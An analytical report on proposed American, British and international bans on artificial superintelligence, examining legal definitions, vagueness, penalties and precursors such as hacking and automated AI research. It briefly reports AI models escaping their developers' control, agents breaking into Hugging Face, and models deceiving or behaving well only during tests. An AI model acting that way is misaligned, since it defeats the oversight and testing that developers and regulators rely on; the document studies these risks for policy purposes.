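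The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer that tests its model and publishes the results, as OpenAI did with Astra, would give prosecutors evidence that it knew of the risk. A company that ran fewer tests would leave less evidence, so the penalties could discourage careful testing unless the new department required it.

People who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face dissolution, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Dissolving a company would be unusual for the federal government, because most American companies are incorporated under state law.

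### A pause with an uncertain end

The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same threshold the EU uses. More than 30 existing models probably exceed it. The EU lets a company continue past the threshold, but the American bill would make it stop, so developers would have a much stronger reason to finish training just below it, at 9 × 10²⁴ operations for example. DeepSeek's V3, which took about a third of the threshold, would not be covered by the pause. The precursor ban might still apply to such a model, because that ban depends on what a system can do.

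The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until 2013. Opponents of the department who refused to fund it or confirm its leaders would prolong a pause they also opposed. A president who wanted to end the pause quickly could fill the posts and issue a short set of permissive rules.

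After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of outside experts would advise the department.

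The department's supervision of removal is hard to reconcile with the ban on possession. Suppose a company discovers that its new model can hack into well-defended computers. Engineers may need weeks to remove that ability without damaging the rest of the model, and during that time the company possesses a forbidden system. The department would need clear authority to let the company continue. Outside researchers would need similar permission, since they cannot learn how to remove a dangerous ability without a model that has it.

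Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 Senate bill on AI testing would have the Energy Department assess the potential for AI systems to reach superintelligence and recommend what to do, as Reason (2025) reports. Congress would gather evidence before deciding on a ban, whereas Sanders and Casar would impose the ban first because they think the evidence might arrive too late.

### Three phrases under the vagueness tests

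Three phrases associated with the bill raise different problems under the fair-notice and arbitrary-enforcement tests.

The phrase "can easily be modified" comes from the sponsors' summary of 3 September and doesn't appear in Stan's account of the definitions in the introduced bill. But a capability ban probably needs similar wording, because otherwise a company could switch off a forbidden ability before an inspection and switch it back on afterward.

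American gun law has a close equivalent in its definition of a firearm, which includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court held that this wording could cover a kit of parts, and noted that a novice had turned one kit into a working gun in 21 minutes. Judges in such cases can consider the time, tools and skill the conversion requires.

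A model is harder to judge because people can modify it in many ways, such as changing its instructions, connecting it to other software, letting it reason for longer or training it further. A change might take a specialist an afternoon but be impossible for an ordinary customer. What counts as easy can also change after release. If researchers published a cheap new training method, a lawful model could become illegal without its developer doing anything. A drafter could reduce this problem by capping the cost of the modification and counting only methods known at release.

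The effect of "could lead to" depends on whether the six precursors are a complete list. If they are, the phrase only explains why Congress chose them, and a developer can concentrate on those six. If they are examples, prosecutors could add others, such as skill at coding, mathematics or long-term planning, because each of these could also lead to superintelligence.

An open-ended list would invite comparison with *Johnson v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the phrase "a serious potential risk". "Could lead to" requires even less, because it sets no minimum probability or time limit. The government could reasonably reply that judges in *Johnson* had to imagine the typical version of a crime, whereas a jury could examine a real AI model. The Court also said it did not doubt laws under which juries apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct.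 But a jury in an AI case would still have to decide whether one of the model's abilities might contribute to something nobody has built. Making the list complete and deleting "could lead to" would remove most of the difficulty.

"Automate or greatly accelerate" contains two separate tests. The first is unclear because automating "the process" of AI research, as the bill puts it, could mean automating part of it or all of it. Software has automated parts of that process for years, for example by trying thousands of training settings and keeping the best, so the ban covers a large amount of ordinary software if automating one part is enough. If a system must automate the whole process, the ban applies only when a laboratory could run without its scientists. The second test has no numerical threshold, so a company that measured a 30% gain in its researchers' speed would not know whether the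 ban applied.

Courts usually resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a judge might well choose the second reading. That would save the clause from a vagueness challenge but leave it with little effect on the systems that worry the sponsors. Until a court ruled, prosecutors could charge one company over its coding assistant and ignore many others with similar products, which is what the test against arbitrary enforcement is meant to prevent.

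### Whether current models already qualify

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. In early November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, as Reason reports.

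As a rough calculation, if the earlier pace of progress was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would be between 1 and 1.5. AI would then have made progress between a third faster and twice as fast. Progress that would take four years without AI would take three years at the lower figure and two at the upper. For the purposes of the bill, most people would say that doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates progress, but a defence lawyer could reasonably dispute that a one-third increase does.

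The estimate has two limits as evidence in court. Well-specified tasks have clear measures of success, but much research consists of deciding what to try. METR also estimated the effect of AI across a company, while the bill concerns what a particular system has the capacity to do, so a prosecutor would have to separate one model's contribution from those of other models, the staff and the company's computers.

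In a second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This strengthens the case that they can automate parts of AI research. But these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, and legislators are proposing prison terms that would depend on such measurements.

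The other precursors can settle the matter for some models, because one is enough.

| Precursor | Evidence about current models | Whether they qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR's November estimates | Depends on the meaning of "automate" and "greatly" |
| Hacking into computers | Astra took control of a hardened operating system, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes, for the strongest models |
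| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons | Uncertain, since failing to rule out an ability does not prove it |
| Deceiving humans | A chatbot can maintain a false story when a user asks it to | Yes, on the ordinary meaning of the word |
| Modifying its own functions | Some coding agents can rewrite the instructions and tools they use | Yes if these count as functions, but perhaps not if the model must change its own weights |

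Deception is the broadest of these. A model that can play a murderer in a detective game must be able to mislead the other players. An engineer could train it to refuse to deceive, but the capacity might remain, and a different prompt might bring it out. The bill would be easier to apply if it covered only models that deceive their developers or users without being told to. Testers could look for that behaviour, but they could miss it in a model that behaved well only during tests.

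### Unclear text and broad coverage

Critics often object both that companies cannot tell what the bill covers and that it plainly covers systems people now use. If the bill does plainly cover a particular model, the model's developer has little basis for complaining about lack of notice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it for being vague as applied to others.

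Both objections can be right about different systems. Astra's hacking ability is well documented, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the hacking precursor was unclear. A small company whose assistant helps engineers fix training software would have a better argument that "automate" is unclear. The law's vagueness would matter most to smaller developers, who also have less money for legal advice.

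The Reason article makes both objections but concentrates on the second. It points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw leading models. This is a strong argument about the bill's likely effect, but it would be weaker in court, where judges give more weight to a statute's text than to a politician's press release.

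The sponsors would disagree that this is a defect, because in their view a bill that left current development alone would fail at its main purpose. Sanders said he wanted to "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI", and the September announcement cited models that had already escaped their developers' control.

This answers the objection to the pause better than the objection to the precursor ban. The pause would stop a company from training a stronger model, but the precursor ban could make it a crime to possess a model the company sold last year. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. But a medical model built on a leading general-purpose model could inherit its ability to hack or deceive. Congress could exempt models already on sale, but some of the systems that prompted the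 bill would then remain in use.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, objects mainly to the ban's permanence. He thinks a pause may be necessary, possibly for several years, and he called for an AI agency when he testified to the Senate in 2023. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed a permanent ban imposed by the United States alone. He was responding to the 3 September announcement, before the sponsors introduced the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying a "more measured approach" was necessary.

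The bill partly addresses the complaint about acting alone by making it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use measures such as export controls to stop its development elsewhere. The domestic ban would not depend on other countries joining. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. His reply supports binding rules in general, but it does not address what would happen if foreign laboratories continued.

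Supporters argue that some uncertainty in the definition is acceptable. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the view that laws routinely regulate categories that experts must interpret, and that proof of superintelligence may come too late to act on. The first point is true, but experts can supply a clear boundary only when they broadly agree. The prosecution in the American drug case about "substantially similar" substances failed because chemists disagreed. The new department could help by publishing tests before anyone faced charges, and the bill's expert board could advise on them.

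Some employees of AI companies support the bill. In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

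### Free speech and permission to build

Even a clearly worded bill could violate the First Amendment if it stopped people from publishing research, because American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before publication, than of punishment afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

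The closest precedent on dangerous technical knowledge, however, weakly supports restricting publication. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. The case also shows that an order against one publisher does little once others know the same facts.

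Computer code is a hard case for the First Amendment because it both expresses ideas and makes machines do things. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a government licence to publish his encryption program online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

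Code that is protected as speech can still be regulated. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the law was aimed at what the program did.

This distinction supports Mark and Scher's conclusion that the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not model weights. Researchers can read an algorithm and learn from it, whereas weights are billions of numbers that people use mainly by running them. A developer could reply that weights also carry information and that researchers study them, but a court would probably treat a ban on releasing a dangerous model as a rule about what the model does.

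A licence for large training runs would therefore have a better chance in court than most other designs. It would regulate the operation of thousands of chips, and a company denied a licence could still publish its ideas. The department could apply the rule without reading anyone's research. A rule requiring approval before weights are released would be somewhat easier to challenge, especially if officials could refuse because they disliked a model's output.

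Compulsory secrecy for AI research would be the hardest to defend, because it would be the kind of prior restraint that Mark and Scher warn about. The government might be able to show that detailed instructions that would let anyone build a catastrophic system pose an immediate and irreparable threat. It would probably fail to show this for a general paper on more efficient training, even if the paper's method would bring superintelligence closer.

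Whether S. 5493 would survive a legal challenge thus depends partly on how courts read "develop". If the word means training a system, the ban mostly regulates conduct rather than speech. If it also covers writing and publishing an algorithm, the bill could stop academic research before anyone had built a system. The ban on funding raises a similar problem when the money goes to a university scientist working on theory. A definition limited to training and operating models would make both prohibitions easier to defend.

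The procedure for granting charters and approvals could also affect whether the law survives a court challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing system for speech must include prompt decisions and prompt review by a court, with the burden of proof on the censor. These requirements might not apply to a licence for training runs, but Congress could reduce the legal risk by including deadlines and court review anyway. Putting the burden of proof on the government would have a bigger drawback, because the developer usually knows the model better than the government does.

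### Prospects and a narrower ban

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. The bill has little chance of passing in its present form. Republicans control both houses of the current Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

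President Trump also opposes the idea behind the bill. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race with China. Forkast reports that all G20 members endorsed principles the same month that advise governments against creating regulators specifically for AI. They did so at a meeting co-hosted by two senior American officials. A cabinet department for AI would contradict that advice.

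The bill's immediate use may be political. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). But the issue doesn't divide neatly by party. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September with Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

The name of the banned technology has become confusing. Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it "sound fake". An executive order of 29 September then told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", but left the legal definition unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order would not make every chatbot illegal under S. 5493, because the bill has its own definitions. But a voter who hears the government call a spam filter "Super Intelligence" could easily think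 that Sanders wants to ban all AI.

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. In early November he wrote "Ban RSI" on social media, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. He would restrict the practice until people have better control of the situation.

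When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. The bill offers little help because it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The closest it comes to a definition is the clause about automating or greatly accelerating AI research, so a smaller bill that copied the clause would have the same ambiguities.

The definition would determine whether the smaller bill changed anything. At many companies, AI already writes research code that engineers check. With more automation, AI would choose the experiments, and with full automation it would design, train and start its successor without human approval. Banning only full automation would leave the acceleration that METR measured largely unaffected, while banning every use of AI in AI research would stop work that companies do every day.

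Congress could instead regulate the decision to start a training run. It could require a named employee to approve each large run, record which parts of the design came from AI, and keep the records for inspectors. A company would know before starting a run whether it had complied, which it cannot know under a rule about what a finished model might be able to do. However, an employee could approve a design without understanding it. Inspectors could check for a signature, but they would have more trouble showing that the employee had made a real decision.

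## The UK bill to ban artificial superintelligence and its precursors

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026, 15 days before Sanders and Casar introduced S. 5493. The British bill's test is whether a system could overpower or evade the state, while the American bill measures AI systems against human abilities.

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It produced a full draft in May, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The definition of superintelligence that the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted in September differs from the one in the May draft by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". The firm's outline of the rest of the bill also matches the draft. Both include new criminal offences, restrictions on precursors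 and a duty on ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

### A definition based on power over the state

Under the draft, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court applying this definition would avoid the main difficulty with the American one, which is deciding which people and tasks to compare the system with.

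The five verbs differ greatly in strength. Only an extraordinary system could neutralise the army, but criminals circumvent the police every day. Suppose a gang uses an AI agent that shuts down hospital computers for ransom and hides its tracks so well that detectives cannot trace it. The agent has arguably damaged national security by circumventing the police, though few experts would call it superintelligent. Yet the bill would allow a system that outdid every living scientist but could not resist the authorities.

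Sobel and ControlAI had earlier proposed an amendment covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The draft bill does not require the system to act on its own, so a tool directed by a hostile government could qualify.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

The draft bill also covers precursors to superintelligence, because nobody can test a model against a real army. The Home Secretary must list some precursors in regulations and may add others later.

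| Precursor | What the Home Secretary must list | What the draft does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing power from chips designed for AI | Makes designated suppliers keep records of their customers |
| Skill | Breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons | Requires developers to take precautions against improving it, and makes deliberate improvement a crime |
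| Accelerant | Automated AI research | Bans work toward it |

The draft sets no limit on computing power, unlike the American bill with its pause at 10²⁵ operations. A designated supplier would record each customer's identity, how much computing power they received and, as far as the supplier knew, what it was for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspected crime, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

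Under the UK bill, a model has a precursor skill only if it can exercise the skill "independently", with people doing little more than providing access or following its directions. Software that can hack only when an expert guides it through each step does not count. Manipulation means getting people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm, so lying to players in a detective game does not count either, though it may under the American bill.

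An accelerant is a research aim. Automated AI research counts as one if AI systems do a substantial part of the work and influence its goals or methods without a person approving these before each important stage. This test is clearer than the American phrase "automate or greatly accelerate", because a laboratory can record who approved what. But a token approval might be enough to avoid this definition. For skills, the draft disregards people whose involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", but its clause on automated research has no such wording.

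### Intent, recklessness and a presumption of risk

The bill would make it a crime to engage intentionally in work designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. Facilitation includes work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, so a developer could be guilty without wanting to build superintelligence. It would be no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, was a by-product of other research or complied with a voluntary safety code, such as a company's own framework for dangerous models.

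Developers could also be guilty through recklessness. Prosecutors would have to show a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and that the defendant either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. A defendant who never noticed the risk could therefore be convicted. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords rejected that kind of test for criminal damage. It cleared two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop without realising that the fire would spread. The draft's test is less harsh than the rejected one because it takes account of what the defendant knew.

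The court would presume the first element, a substantial risk, if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill or had a material connection with one. The draft does not say whether the defendant could rebut this presumption with evidence, but British judges would probably allow it. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords considered a drug law that seemed to make a defendant prove he had not known what was in his bag. Most of the judges thought that, to respect the presumption of innocence, he should only have to raise the issue with some evidence, and prosecutors should then have to disprove his claim. That offence carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, as the proposed offence would.

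A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it continued. Work on automated AI research would carry the same penalties. Failing to take the required precautions would be a lesser offence, with a fine set by ministers. The May draft's penalty clause for this offence mistakenly refers to subsection 7 of the relevant section, which is about reviewing an official assessment, instead of subsection 9, which contains the offence. Judges can correct obvious slips in a statute, but they are reluctant to when the result is a criminal penalty.

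### A defensive model that learns to attack

Suppose a security company in Bristol, with yearly revenue of £5 million, sells a model that finds and repairs flaws in its clients' networks. The company trains a new version by rewarding repairs that withstand attack, and the model writes the attacks itself. Without human help, the new version can break into 45 of 100 practice networks, up from 20 for the old version.

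The model has a precursor skill because it can break into networks independently. The company's ownership of the practice networks makes no difference, since the clause concerns what the model can do. The improvement is almost certainly material. The draft's test for this is whether a qualified expert would see a "meaningful increase" in ability. That test formally applies only to the duty to take precautions, but a court would probably use it for the more serious offences too.

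Whether the company broke the law intentionally depends on what it designed the training to do. If the engineers wanted stronger attacks so that the model would learn better repairs, prosecutors could say they intended to improve a precursor skill, and their defensive purpose would not excuse them. If they wanted only better repairs, they would have a good answer to the claim of intent, and prosecutors would probably rely on recklessness instead.

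The court would then presume a substantial risk because of the rise from 20 to 45. To defend itself, the company would want to show that it had considered the risk and that a reasonable firm in its position would have continued. It could point to its data filters, its test results from each stage of training and any decision to stop when the score began to climb. Under the draft, courts are to consider whether a defendant ignored test results, so a company that saw a score of 30 and kept training would struggle to defend itself. Missing a required precaution connected with the improvement would by itself establish recklessness unless the company had evidence to the contrary.

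Vetting its customers would probably not help OpenAI much. Courts would give no credit for extra precautions meant to manage the risks of superintelligence rather than prevent it, and OpenAI relied heavily on such restrictions when it released Astra.

The engineers could face charges too, because the draft treats anyone partly responsible for a company's offence as having committed it. To avoid liability, an individual must show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known they were doing so and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who ran the tests would struggle to claim they did not know the results. The company could be fined £18 million, more than three times its yearly revenue. It might reduce its liability by reporting the jump promptly, since ministers would have to create a scheme for firms that took the required measures but still got an unintended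 result.

A foreign competitor would face fewer restrictions. The offences apply only to work carried out in the UK, and the draft bans selling or running a model only if it is superintelligent. A company could therefore train a stronger hacking model in California and sell it in Bristol, unless a court held that the model was already superintelligent or ministers issued an emergency order against it.

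The government's own researchers at the AI Security Institute might also break the ban when they test advanced models. They give the models better tools and instructions to find out how well the models can attack, which could count as improving a precursor skill. The draft bill applies to government bodies and has no general exemption for research.

### Whether developers can hold an ability down

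The precautions would have to include filtering training data and ensuring that training does not reward the forbidden skills. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried filtering cyberattack material out of the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%.

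Filtering removed about a sixth of the gain (9.5 of 57.5 points). If Moonshot had done this work in Britain, an expert would almost certainly have called the remaining 48-point rise a material improvement, and a court would have presumed a substantial risk even though the company had tried to avoid it. This is one company's result on one test, and more thorough filtering combined with changes to the rewards might remove more of the gain.

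Filtering has worked better for biology than for hacking. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. It probably worked better because dangerous biology depends more on specific facts, which a filter can find, while hacking draws on general programming skill. Limiting a model's hacking ability might therefore require making it worse at programming.

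The draft accounts for this problem by requiring developers to identify and manage abilities that are not precursor skills but are likely to improve one. Programming fits that description, so strict regulations could restrict coding assistants in general, while lenient ones would let models get better at hacking as they get better at programming.

Hacking ability is also rising quickly. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, task length would grow about fivefold in a year. Nearly every new leading model would be a material improvement on the last, so in practice the bill could stop British laboratories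 from training stronger general-purpose models. Some supporters would welcome that, but Sobel presented the bill as a ban on superintelligence and spoke of AI's "vast benefits".

### The dispute over defining a ban by its outcome

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) that campaigners often define the AI they want to ban by the disaster they fear, such as human extinction. Such a rule cannot apply until the disaster has happened, when nobody may be left to enforce it. She would instead ban measurable precursors and hold companies strictly liable, meaning that prosecutors or regulators would not have to prove intent or carelessness. Her examples of possible precursors, which she did not offer as formal proposals, include an AI's ability to copy itself and to acquire resources.

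She accepts that ordinary criminal law works with unclear definitions. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does great harm to a few people, but society survives. She also thinks that companies, unlike most defendants, hire lawyers to find the limits of a rule, as multinationals do with tax, and treat fines as a business cost. An AI ban that companies "80% avoided" would fail.

Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures of eight kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. These figures are less like bans than she suggests, because no treaty makes them legal limits. They do give international inspectors a measurable amount to use when deciding how much missing material would be serious.

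One reader of the article objected that many proposals already use measurable limits, such as a ban on owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim had been too broad and said she had meant how campaigners present their case to the public. Another reader thought governments should start with an overly broad ban and narrow it as they learn more, because AI companies will gain political influence while everyone waits for a better definition.

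A third reply cited the American ban on assault weapons, which relied partly on features that made a rifle look military. Hunting rifles that were at least as powerful stayed legal. The reader concluded that a list of precursors may miss the real danger, and that governments should forbid the listed methods along with any new way of reaching the same result. Hernandez answered that company lawyers would work from the written text, whatever its drafters had intended. Her answer is persuasive for ordinary corporate regulation but less so for a criminal law with life sentences, since an executive who risks prison has more reason to avoid anything that might be illegal.

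The British draft avoids the worst version of the problem she describes. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so prosecutors would not have to wait for a catastrophe, and it adds precursors that testers can partly measure. But it gives no numbers for these precursors, and it focuses on how much a model improves rather than how capable it already is. A start-up that raised a weak model's hacking score from 5% to 20% could face prosecution, while a company whose model already scored 90% could keep it at that level.

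Britain's rule that scientists may not grow human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days is a good precedent for supporters of early action. Mary Warnock's committee proposed the limit before scientists could keep embryos alive for nearly that long. Lord Hunt, who as a health minister took the 2001 cloning ban through the House of Lords, cited the rule in January 2026 when he called for a moratorium on superintelligence (Hansard (2026)). The example also supports Hernandez, because scientists can easily tell when they have reached the limit.

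### Leaving the details to ministers

Under the draft bill, the Home Secretary could add a new skill or accelerant by regulation once both Houses of Parliament approved it. Regulations can be changed much faster than an Act. If ministers had been able to change the definition of an embryo this way, they could have dealt with cell nuclear replacement themselves, and the judges in *Quintavalle* would not have had to stretch the 1990 wording.

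Parliament would have less control over the regulations on precautions, which developers would have to follow every day. These regulations would take effect unless either House voted against them, and the Commons has not blocked regulations under that procedure since 1979.

Even detailed regulations would leave developers unsure whether they were breaking the law. Ministers could set tests and thresholds for a material improvement, but under the draft these would be evidence and "not conclusive evidence". If the regulations treated a rise of ten percentage points as material, the Bristol company could stop at nine and still be prosecuted if an expert testified that the nine points were material. British courts, unlike American ones, cannot strike down an Act for vagueness. But they can quash unlawful regulations, and human rights law requires them to interpret offences, where possible, so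 that people can foresee what is criminal.

Another weakness is that the draft sets no deadline for the Home Secretary to list the precursor skills, even though the Act would take effect three months after it became law. Until they were listed, no ability would legally count as a precursor skill, so the presumption of risk could not apply.

Before making the regulations on precautions, the Home Secretary would also have to explain to Parliament why they were adequate and why they went no further than necessary. This would protect developers from arbitrary rules. But Moonshot's result suggests that the minister might struggle to show that data filtering was adequate, and harsher measures that weakened models' programming ability would be harder to justify as necessary. A company could ask a court to quash the regulations on either ground.

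As drafted, the regulations would mostly postpone the uncertainty. They could remove much of it if Parliament shielded developers from prosecution when they stayed below a published threshold, and brought the offences that depend on precursor skills into force only after ministers had published the tests.

### The government's refusal and the bill's prospects

On the day the bill was introduced, the government said it was not the "right approach", although the government was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

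Narayan then claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the data centres and electricity to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstated the law. A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission is more likely to be sued by the copyright owners than prosecuted. Copyright law therefore raises the cost of training in Britain, but a rich enough company could pay it.

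The lack of data centres is a better argument, but it supports both sides. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a ban would do the country little harm but also prevent little. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The draft covers any project that does a substantial part of its technical or organisational work in the UK. DeepMind's London researchers could therefore break the law by designing a model that Google trained abroad, though Google could move the work to California.

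The government prefers to regulate most AI where people use it, through existing regulators, a position it repeated in a written answer on 28 September. But Narayan (2026) told the chair of a Commons committee that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October it proposed a new clause in a separate cyber security bill. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refused. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine it. Smith also warns that regulation already slows access to new models, citing research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the United States.

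Burnham has since taken a more urgent tone. On 30 November he read MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he called the day the start of "a new conversation about AI". The letter describes work close to what the bill calls an accelerant, but Burnham did not endorse the bill.

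The bill is very unlikely to pass without government support. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law but does not guarantee time for a full debate. Parliament scheduled that debate for Friday 13 November. On Fridays when the House debates backbench bills, those from MPs who won a ballot usually go first, and a single MP can block any bill that the House has not reached by the end of the day.

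Sobel's supporters have had more success getting Parliament to discuss the subject. On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI and call for binding rules on the most powerful systems (Davies (2026), *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Some people who want stronger rules still doubt that a ban would work. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the Lords, called a moratorium "unenforceable" in the January debate. He suggested that ministers consider a law compelling companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, which now needs their consent for access. The October clause is much closer to that idea than to Sobel's bill.

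## An international ban and how it would be verified

Neither the American nor the British bill could stop a company from building superintelligence in another country, so both would commit their governments to seeking an international ban. The best-known public call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. Its supporters at its release included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement's website now shows more than 71,000 signatures.

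The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. These conditions make it a moratorium, unlike the permanent ban in S. 5493. But the statement does not specify how many scientists would have to agree, or whether the public in every country would have to support the project, so nobody could tell from it when the conditions had been met. The short wording probably helped attract people who would have disagreed about the details.

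### What the draft treaty would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out what such a ban might require. Its draft treaty has 15 articles and would limit both computing power and research. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

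| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP but below those ceilings | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-class chips together | Allowed only in a registered, monitored facility |

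The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.

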